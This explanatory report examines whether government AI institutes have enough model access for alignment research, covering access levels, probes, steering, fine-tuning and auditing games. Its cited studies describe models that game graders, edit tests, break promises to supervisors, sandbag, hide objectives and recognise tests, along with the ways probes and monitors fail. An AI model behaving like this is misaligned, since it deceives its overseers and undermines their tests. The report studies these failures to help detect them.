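# Do government AI institutes get deep enough access to models for alignment research?

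## What are government AI institutes, and what does access to a model mean?

Government AI institutes are state bodies that test or study advanced AI models. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023, and ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since set up similar organisations. The models belong to the companies that develop them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer normally keeps its best models on its own servers and charges customers to use them. An institute therefore sees only as much of a model as the developer agrees, or is legally required, to show.

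This hardly matters for much testing, because the tester only has to give the model tasks and score the results. Alignment research, the study of why models pursue aims their developers did not intend and how to detect, prevent or correct this, requires more. It often involves examining the numbers inside a model, retraining the model, or comparing it with earlier versions.

### The institutes

The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding a year. In its spending plans, DSIT (2025) set aside £60 million a year for the four years from 2026/27. HM Treasury then announced a further £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). AISI has tested more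 than 30 of the most advanced models, according to DSIT's latest annual report. It also does its own research and lists alignment as one of its areas.

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so its access depends on companies' consent. This made its access vulnerable in the autumn of 2026, when the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days.

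The American centre has been the same body under three names since 2023, and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (US Department of Commerce, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026).

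CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI, ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Its access to models also depends on developers' consent. NIST says on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* that the centre's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST doesn't list alignment among them. The centre can still study it, but its mandate gives it less reason than AISI has to press developers for the access that alignment research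 needs.

The EU AI Office is mainly a regulator. It belongs to the European Commission, which created it by a decision of 24 January 2024. A Commission official put its staff at 145 in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, with 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The rest work on matters such as innovation policy, robotics and health, so the people who might ever examine a frontier model number a few dozen. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Pour Demain, a think tank, found even the projected staffing inadequate, and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

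In the EU, access rests on law. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, request information from their developers and apply sanctions, as the Commission explains on its page *European AI Office*. Access to models, where necessary, became mandatory in August 2026, as the Commission's Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had said it would in a parliamentary answer, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

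At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to link their AI institutes in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in which the AI Office represents the Commission. Membership does not give an institute the right to access any developer's models. The most tangible thing the institutes share is software. Several of them, including the American centre, run their tests on Inspect, a framework that AISI wrote and gives away.

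### How a language model is made and run

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, which multiply and add using numbers called weights. A large model has many billions of weights, and once the model is finished they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The intermediate numbers that each layer produces are called activations, and they change with the input.

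The last layer gives a score, called a logit, to every token in the model's vocabulary. The software then converts these scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j, where z_i is the score of token i. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

Training is the process that sets the weights. The training program takes a stretch of text, has the model predict the next token and computes a loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With p = 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and with p = 0.01 it is about 4.6. The program then works out the gradient: for each weight w, the quantity ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss would change if that one weight moved a little. It shifts every weight a small step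 in the direction that lowers the loss,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Researchers also use gradients without training anything, for instance to find out which parts of an input pushed the model towards a given answer.

During this stage, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The resulting model only continues text. To make it an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them, the developer trains it further on chosen data, which is called fine-tuning, and usually also rewards it for whole answers that score well. A helpful-only model is a version that has gone through this process without learning the usual refusals.

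Most of the strongest models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this text like any other output, so reading it doesn't require access to the model's internals. It does require the developer's permission, because developers often show ordinary customers only a summary.

### The ladder of access

Black-box access lets an outsider send inputs to a model and read its outputs, sometimes including its chain of thought. It can also include things customers don't get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists helpful-only models, the ability to switch off the safety filters around a model, and the ability to query checkpoints from various points in training. But nobody can try every input, so a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular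 trigger is present, can go undetected through any amount of ordinary questioning.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals. The simplest are log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. If a model facing a multiple-choice question picks the dangerous option once in a thousand tries, someone who can only sample answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, while someone with log-probabilities can get the probability from a single run. Charnock and colleagues also include in grey-box access the ability to observe selected activations and to fine-tune the model on one's own data. This access increases the developer's risk, because a skilled outsider can infer facts about the model's size and design from log-probabilities.

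White-box access lets a researcher read every activation, change activations mid-run to see how the output changes, compute gradients, and fine-tune with a custom loss function, which means training the model towards any objective that can be written as a formula. In its fullest form it includes the weights themselves, but most of these operations do not strictly require a copy of the weights. A developer can run the operations on its own servers at the researcher's request, or let the researcher work on its premises, an arrangement known as structured access.

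Outside-the-box access is more a separate kind of access than a higher step on this ladder. It covers the training data, code, documentation, the developer's internal test results and conversations with its staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors of AI companies to see training processes, records of how a company allocates its computing power, governance records and staff interviews as well as model internals. Neither kind of access can replace the other. A researcher with the full weights may still not know which training data produced a behaviour, and Charnock and colleagues observe that some flaws, including backdoors, remain very hard to find from outputs alone even for someone who has the whole dataset.

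### A taxonomy made for a different purpose

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it. Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper to fill that gap. They separate three dimensions (access to the model, information about it, and time to work) and combine them into three levels, AL1 to AL3. In their reading, each level corresponds to one of the standards that the Code mentions.

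| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Black-box: queries, chain of thought, helpful-only versions, checkpoints to sample from, filters on or off | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, control of sampling, the filters' responses | AL2 plus full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss, the filters themselves |
| Model information | System prompt, intended behaviour, broad topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance | AL1 plus internal evaluation methods, tool and sampling settings | AL2 plus a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, safety training data |
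| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

They think AL1 might be enough for a minor update to an existing model, AL2 for a release with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 for a step-change or when the decision to release depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 today. They worked from public information, so a developer may privately have given some evaluators more access than the scheme assumes.

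The time evaluators have with a model is a separate dimension of access. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week, which is enough to run existing tests but not to design new ones. Deeper access helps little in that time because the methods that use it take longer to set up. However, access to log-probabilities saves days because they give a firmer result from fewer runs.

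The scheme provides a common vocabulary, but Charnock and colleagues designed it for tests of dangerous capabilities, and it fits alignment research only loosely. They class observing activations as a grey-box method but don't include it until AL3, so an institute with everything on the AL2 list could fine-tune a model and still be unable to observe its activations. They count checkpoints as black-box access because the evaluator only queries them, but someone studying how an unwanted aim develops may want to compare the checkpoints' internals. Twenty business days is a sensible period for examining one model before one release, but a research project that trains many variants of a model, or follows a single question across several generations of models, has no such natural end.

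Evaluation differs from alignment research. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. The AI Security Institute, for instance, tested the hacking skills of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, against those of closed ones. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A tester can make this comparison just by running the models and scoring what they do, but the comparison is valid only if the models were trying. A model that deliberately performs below its ability on a test is sandbagging, and finding out whether and why models do this is alignment research. To detect sandbagging, researchers can collect activations from runs in which a model is known to have held back and from runs in which it did its best, then fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart.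 The probe checks a weighted sum of the activations against a threshold, and researchers can then apply it to runs where they don't know whether the model held back. Charnock and colleagues mention such probes as a reason to grant access to activations. Nobody can build one for a given model with only black-box access to it. Whether the institutes' access is deep enough therefore depends on which level of access each kind of alignment research needs and which level the institutes have.

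## What does each kind of alignment research need from a model?

Alignment research can require anything from no model at all to control over a model's training. These needs don't correspond closely to how much of a model the developer shares. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) warned that talk of a "spectrum of access" can wrongly suggest that usefulness rises in proportion to access. For example, developers often withhold the chain of thought, which is only text, but some have sold fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

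### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test puts a model in a situation where it could do something its developer would not want. The tester repeats the situation many times and counts how often the model does it. One such test, Broken Promises Coding, appears in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, but it cannot finish its programming task without that tool. The score is the share of runs in which it breaks the promise. With 300 runs, a measured rate of 87% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

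The tester supplies the instructions and simulated tools, and the model returns text and tool calls, so black-box access is enough. But an ordinary customer account may not be. Charnock and colleagues point out that a commercial product's safeguards can hide what the model itself would do, and that query limits can leave too few runs for a reliable result. The tester also needs the same version of the model to stay available, or nobody can repeat the test after the developer replaces it. A developer can fix all of these problems without showing anyone the model's internals.

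A harder problem is that a model can behave well for a bad reason. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right, and nobody could distinguish this from seeking the coin until the coin was placed elsewhere.

They study a similar fault in language models, called reward-seeking. In reinforcement learning, a grader (usually an automated program) scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A reward-seeking model does whatever it predicts the grader will reward, even when its users or developer want something else. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one produce the same outputs.

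One way to investigate why a model behaves well is to tell it in the prompt that the grader wants one thing and the user another, and see which it does. This works badly if the model can recognise a test. In one run that Højmark and colleagues show, the model sided with the users, and its stated reason was that graders would reward doing so. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, also treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. In both cases, the tester sees the right behaviour but learns little about its cause.

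### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought sometimes shows the cause. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's shorter account for OpenAI's research blog, gives an example from a late checkpoint of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. Its chain of thought shows that it had concluded it should give an even number, though the answer alone looks like a slip.

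To measure how common such examples are, researchers usually have another model read thousands of chains of thought and mark the ones that mention, say, a grader or a test. They need the full text from every run, because a summary written for customers may well leave out the passing remarks about a grader that they are looking for as evidence.

Reading the chain of thought also helps to interpret behavioural tests. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* (2026), researchers at AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire found that newer open-weight models more often remark that they may be in a test, and that this inflates their safety scores. Testers need the chain of thought to score those runs separately instead of averaging them with the rest.

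But models also act on things they don't write down. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of runs and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least 7% of runs included such actions without any mention of the grader. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor that reads activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

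### Probes and steering

A monitor of this kind can be as simple as a probe, the classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations. Take a probe for sandbagging, and suppose that at the chosen layer, on the last token of the question, the model has only three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5). (A real model has thousands.) The probe has a weight for each of them, w = (0.8, −0.4, 1.0), and a bias of −1.5, which sets how much evidence it takes to raise the alarm. The score is

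w · h + b = (0.8 × 2) + (−0.4 × −1) + (1.0 × 0.5) − 1.5 = 1.0.

The logistic function turns the score into the probe's estimated probability that the model is holding back, 1 / (1 + e^(−1.0)) ≈ 0.73.

An API returns the text of the answer but not h, so a customer can't do even the first multiplication. The customer can't work out h from the text either, because the same text can come with different values of h. On another question the model might give the same answer, "C", with h = (0, −1, 0.5). The score would then be −0.6 and the probability about 0.35, below the usual alarm threshold of 0.5.

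Fitting the probe takes activations too. If the first run above was a training example in which the prompt told the model to hold back, the right output was 1 and the probe fell short by 0.27. The fitting program then adds a small multiple of h to the weights:

w ← w + η (1 − 0.73) h.

With η = 0.1, the weights become roughly (0.854, −0.427, 1.013). The bias moves to −1.473 by the same rule, and the probability for that run rises to 0.76. The program repeats this over many runs of both kinds until the errors stop shrinking.

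A probe may detect something that merely accompanies sandbagging. If every sandbagging run in the training set contained an instruction to hold back, the probe may have learned to detect the instruction, and it will then miss a model that holds back unprompted. Researchers can check for this by steering, which means changing the activations while the model is running and observing the effect on the output. Subtracting w from h in the example gives (1.2, −0.6, −0.5), which lowers the probe's score from 1.0 to −0.8. The remaining layers then continue from the altered numbers. If the model now does better on the task, the probe's direction is probably involved in holding back. If nothing changes, the probe may have found only a correlate. Researchers usually repeat the run with a random change of the same size, since any large enough disturbance will alter a model's answers.

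Anthropic has both read and written to activations in its own models. According to Højmark and colleagues, its report on Claude Fable 5 describes probes showing that the model internally distinguishes training environments where cheating is easier from those where it is harder. The distinction grew sharper over training. When Anthropic steered the model away from its internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. That is much better evidence than a correlation, and it required writing to the activations as well as reading them.

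### Sparse autoencoders and other interpretability tools

A probe finds only what a researcher has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for meaningful directions in the activations without labels. It first turns h into a much longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁),  ĥ = W₂f + b₂,

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises

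‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the network learns to describe each h with only a few of them. Researchers then find the texts that most activate a given feature and try to name it. A feature that responds to exam rubrics, unit tests and marking schemes might represent grading.

Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more data than fitting a probe. If a layer has 4,096 activations and each takes two bytes, a probe fitted on 5,000 runs, with one token from each, needs about 41 megabytes. A sparse autoencoder trained on a billion tokens from the same layer needs about 8 terabytes. A developer that would let a researcher export the smaller file might refuse the larger one, even though both count as "access to activations". The alternative is to train the autoencoder on the developer's own machines.

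In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run into another to find which layer's activations change the behaviour. For example, the activations might come from a run where the model kept its promise and go into one where the model broke it. Trying every layer and token in turn is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. If y is the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of calling the forbidden tool, the estimated effect of a change Δh in an activation h is (∂y/∂h) · Δh. One backward pass gives this estimate for every layer, but an ordinary API only runs models forwards.

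It's less clear how much the most ambitious of these methods contribute to safety. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models and towards problems where it could measure progress. The team had earlier reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. This weakens the argument for exporting activations in bulk much more than the argument for probes and steering, which need modest amounts of data.

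### Fine-tuning

Researchers fine-tune models to draw out abilities the models may be hiding. Suppose a model scores 30% on a chemistry test and a researcher suspects it of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The researcher trains it briefly on correct answers to a few dozen similar questions, then tests it on new ones. That is too little training to teach much chemistry, so a jump to 80% would suggest that the model already had the knowledge. A model that lacks the knowledge should improve much less under the same training, so it can serve as a control. A researcher with only black-box access can try other prompts, but a sandbagging model can underperform on those too.

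LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 17 million weights, a correction of rank 32 has about 262,000 trainable numbers, or 1.6% as many. The developer can keep both the model and the correction on its servers while the researcher sends training data and queries the fine-tuned model.

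Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning to get round the problem of models that recognise a test. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds and had a language model expand each into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one world OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other world the preferences are the opposite. The team trained one copy of a model on each set of documents, gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that mentioned neither preference, and computed

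gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the users prefer them).

If the copies write comprehensions in 90% and 10% of cases, the gap is 80 points, which means the model follows the grader's preference. A gap of −80 would mean it follows the users' preference. A model with a fixed tendency to write comprehensions would do so equally often in both worlds, so its gap would be zero.

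The team had first tried describing one party's preference at a time, but this failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law preferred comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and started writing comprehensions. The team could tell whom the model was serving only when two parties' preferences directly conflicted.

That model was one of three model organisms that the team built to check the method. They started from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and put it in simulated offices where the grader, the users and the leadership wanted different things. For each organism, they told the model to serve one of the three parties and kept only the runs in which it did. Then they deleted the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own goal, and fine-tuned it on the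 result. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three organisms. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the organism loyal to users favouring the grader by a small margin. The team thinks this happened because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this organism had learned its role least well.

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, provided a more independent check. It had used reinforcement learning to train two open-weight models that cheated at programming tasks by editing the tests. In the version based on gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the version based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2 in the original. Redwood had already noticed that the gpt-oss-120b version began cheating more readily.

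Højmark and colleagues concede that a small amount of fine-tuning probably gives a model organism surface habits rather than deep preferences, so a method that works on model organisms may still fail on a flaw that arose by itself in ordinary training. Researchers have to study ordinary training to find out whether the method works on such flaws.

### Studying how traits arise in training

OpenAI gave the team access to four checkpoints from a single reinforcement-learning run of o3. The run aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The team fine-tuned 36 variants of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features of coding style, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. They then ran the resulting 144 models on 14 sets of programming tasks.

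During the run, the model sided more and more with the grader. The average gap grew in every pairing that included the grader and changed less in pairings such as users against leadership. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that later checkpoints were better at absorbing the documents, because a general improvement should have widened the other gaps too. The trend was strong on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the team does not know why.

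They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one world, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership demanded finishing the task at any cost. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise to the supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
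| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before any fine-tuning, so the documents did not make it dishonest. But once the model had learned from the documents that the grader wanted honesty, it nearly always kept its promise. That is also worrying, because it suggests that the honesty depended on what the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model had to choose whether to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

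Only OpenAI could have supplied these checkpoints, because they came from before safety training and a developer's customers get only the finished model. The method also requires fine-tuning each checkpoint dozens of times, so query access would not have been enough. The team said on the forum LessWrong that it had put the synthetic documents online, so anyone can reuse them, but outsiders have no o3 checkpoints to train on them. Apollo did not do the work alone, and the paper credits Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI with most of the training and its infrastructure.

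The result comes from one run of one model family, and the first attempt to repeat it elsewhere did not find the effect. That attempt, a course project by vigji (2026), *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, a fully open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's to produce the effect, or the o3 run may have been unusual. More checkpoints from frontier developers would help to decide between these explanations, but outsiders can currently get them only if a developer agrees. Højmark and colleagues recommend looking for reward-seeking during training as well as after a model's release.

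Checkpoints show that a trait grew, but finding out why requires changing the training and seeing whether the trait changes too. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood propose a theory for such experiments. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it across several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

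*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the question with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, and its simplest form shows what such a theory has to measure. Let s be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if not, and let r be the factor by which one training update multiplies the probability of that answer. Then

change in the average of s = Cov(r, s),

the covariance of r and s over the model's answers before the update. Suppose half of a model's answers mention the grader, and an update makes each of those 1.2 times as likely and each of the others 0.8 times as likely. The average of r × s is 0.6, the average of r is 1 and the average of s is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The share of answers that mention the grader rises from 50% to 60%.

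A trait can spread even if the reward doesn't depend on it. If answers that mention the grader happen to be better, rewarding quality also makes mentions of the grader more common. The study tested this on a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's quality, but traits that correlated with quality became more common and traits that correlated negatively with it became rarer. The study then tracked traits in both the activations and the outputs of small language models.

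To calculate r for a real model, a researcher needs closely spaced checkpoints that give the probabilities of the same answers before and after an update. To test a claim about causes, the researcher must also rerun training with a different reward or different tasks while keeping everything else the same. For a frontier model, only the developer has the training code, tasks and computing power to do that.

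### Work that needs little or no special access

Kembery and colleagues cite research showing that safety researchers need "significant access" to AI systems. This is true for studies of a particular closed model, but a good deal of alignment research isn't about any particular model, and most of that work doesn't need a developer's permission.

Theory is the clearest case of research that needs little from a current model. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training should favour reasoning about reward over habits that happen to earn it, and hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, works on a different kind of system from today's language models. He expects the dangerous AI to use a more powerful learning algorithm, like that of the human brain, so the weights of a current model would be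 of limited use to him.

Proofs about scalable oversight don't need a model either, only definitions and mathematics. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system whose work is too long or too difficult for the supervisor to check. One proposal, debate, has two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. If one of them presents an argument of 1,024 steps with a mistake in it, the judge can't check every step. But the opponent can say which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds the judge has a single step to check. Theorists have proved that under ideal play a judge with limited computing time can settle far harder problems this way than by working alone. Testing whether real models would debate honestly enough for the proof to matter does require access to them.

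Researchers who study human judges test, for instance, whether people spot errors in an argument more often when an AI assistant helps them. Such a study needs participants, questions with known answers and a publicly available model. Researchers may need to repeat it with stronger models, but they can usually do so through the same public interface.

Researchers can also design and debug most tests without privileged access. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked. They built and validated much of it on open-weight models, but needed OpenAI's checkpoints for the part about o3. Training experiments are also possible outside the frontier developers, on a smaller scale. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put agents through more than 100 training sequences at Cambridge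 and observed their behavior in over 250 unfamiliar environments. An institute with no special access could do all of this work except the part on o3, but it could not find out whether the results apply to the closed models it was set up to study.

Except in its first row, the table lists the minimum access each method needs on a closed model. An "ordinary API" here means the paid interface that any customer can use.

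| Method | Minimum access | Does an ordinary API supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory, oversight proofs, human studies, most test design | None, or any public model | Yes, where a model is needed at all |
| Behavioural tests | Many queries to a fixed version of the model; for some tests, safeguards off | Mostly, but with safeguards on and limits on queries |
| Study of the chain of thought | The full reasoning text of every run | Often only a summary |
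| Probes | Reading activations at chosen layers and tokens | No |
| Steering and activation patching | Reading activations and changing them mid-run | No |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations in bulk, or computing on the developer's machines | No |
| Gradient-based interpretability | Backward passes through the model | No |
| Fine-tuning to draw out hidden abilities | Fine-tuning on the researcher's own data | Only if the developer sells fine-tuning for that model |
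| Model organisms | Fine-tuning, sometimes with the researcher's own reward | In part, if the developer sells fine-tuning and accepts the data |
| Tracing a trait through a training run | Several checkpoints; for the o3 study, fine-tuning of each | No |
| Testing what causes a trait | Control of the rewards, tasks and computing power in training | No |

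## How much does deeper access change what researchers find?

A method that needs deeper access to a model doesn't necessarily find more. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside audits, which then relied mainly on queries, needed more access. They wrote that white-box access lets auditors mount stronger attacks, interpret a model more thoroughly and fine-tune it, and that outside-the-box access helps them aim their tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but says that it works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access and gives results that reflect how the system behaves in practice.

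Since then, several teams have compared what auditors find with different tools. Most plant a flaw in a model and test whether people or AI agents who haven't been told what it is can find it. The teams need a known flaw to check the auditors' answers against.

### A planted objective

In March 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to be reward-seeking, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams who knew nothing about the training investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026). Their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

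This result appears to clearly favor deeper access, but it's hard to say which part of the access mattered. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, and searching a dataset for suspicious documents requires no interpretability. Only one team worked without the weights and data, and another team might have succeeded with the same queries.

The game also included no benign models, so a team lost nothing by being suspicious. An institute testing a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a false alarm could delay a release.

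### Two sandbagging models among five

AISI added benign models in a game that it ran with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbagging. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests, and Oak only on a set of hacking challenges. The other three were benign, although the red team gave two of them odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of the same size received the weights of all five and had to identify which were sandbagging and on which tests.

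In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and fit probes, but it could not train the models or compute gradients. It judged one of the five models correctly. It was more than 90% confident that each of the benign models was sandbagging, and wrote that only Cedar should be deployed.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. It identified Cedar and dropped its suspicion of one benign model, but it also dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, so it was right about two of the five models. Flipping a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, so the scores alone are poor evidence that fine-tuning helped. The results of the ten individual methods are more informative.

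| Access | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries | Reading transcripts | Missed Cedar, raised moderate suspicion of Oak, and made benign models look guilty |
| Queries | Prompting for better performance | Some benign models improved more than Cedar did |
| Queries | Having the model write the user's side of a conversation | Sandbagging models incriminated themselves no more than the others |
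| Activations | Probes for deception | Right about Cedar, failed on Oak, and gave false alarms |
| Activations | Probes for sandbagging* | About as useful as the probes for deception |
| Weights | Adding random noise to the weights* | Slightly larger gains where a model was sandbagging, but unreliable |
| Activations | Sparse autoencoders* | Suspicious features in both sandbagging models, but also in an unmodified one |
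| Fine-tuning | Training on one correct answer from the same test | Restored full performance in Cedar and Oak, and sometimes raised benign models' scores |
| Fine-tuning | Training on one correct answer from another test | Worked on Cedar and failed on Oak |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model not to refuse | No gain |

*Taylor and colleagues tried these only after the game, when they knew the answers.

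Training on a single correct answer worked best. Cedar generally improved more on the tests where it had been holding back more. The team ran out of time to train on the hacking challenges. When Taylor and colleagues did this later, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they think would have been enough to expose Oak.

But Oak had been hiding only 13 points, so most of that gain was not recovered ability. One benign model also gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions. Fine-tuning was therefore much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it to remove any sandbagging.

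A higher score after training will often satisfy an evaluator, who wants to know what the model can do. It is less useful to an alignment researcher who wants to know whether the model was holding back and why, because training can raise the score whether the model hid its ability or needed an example.

One of several reasons the white-box methods disappointed was that the blue team didn't trust their results. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores for deception on many of the tests, but the blue team couldn't establish that they were really detecting deception, so it relied on prompting instead and got Cedar wrong. The team had grounds for doubt, because the probes also fired when a model used double negatives or repeated the options in a multiple-choice question, habits the red team had planted.

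The probes didn't work at all on Oak. The team found this out when it prompted the model to underperform and the probes' scores didn't rise. The probes were right about the other sandbagging model, but the team ignored the result.

Sparse autoencoders produced clues of uncertain value. In Cedar and Oak, they showed features related to errors and hedging. But in the unmodified model that the red team had used to make both, the most active feature during the tests was related to refusing an unethical request, even though that model wasn't refusing anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging.

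It's uncertain how far these findings apply to sandbagging that arises by itself. There were only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate error rates. The red team made both Cedar and Oak from the same open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B. It also directly trained the models to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it in their chains of thought, where a black-box auditor would have the best chance of seeing it.

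Black-box methods did better in the practice round, where the models were simpler. The blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, had some suspicion of the other and raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well on a model that sandbags because of its own goals, since the model could resist the training.

### Fine-tuning as a check on prompting

Fine-tuning can also show how much a tester's prompts miss. Che, Casper and colleagues measured this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They applied eight methods meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. They saved eight checkpoints for each method and added one model from earlier work, for a total of 65 models. Then they tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks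 that search for prompts and six "tampering" attacks that alter activations or weights.

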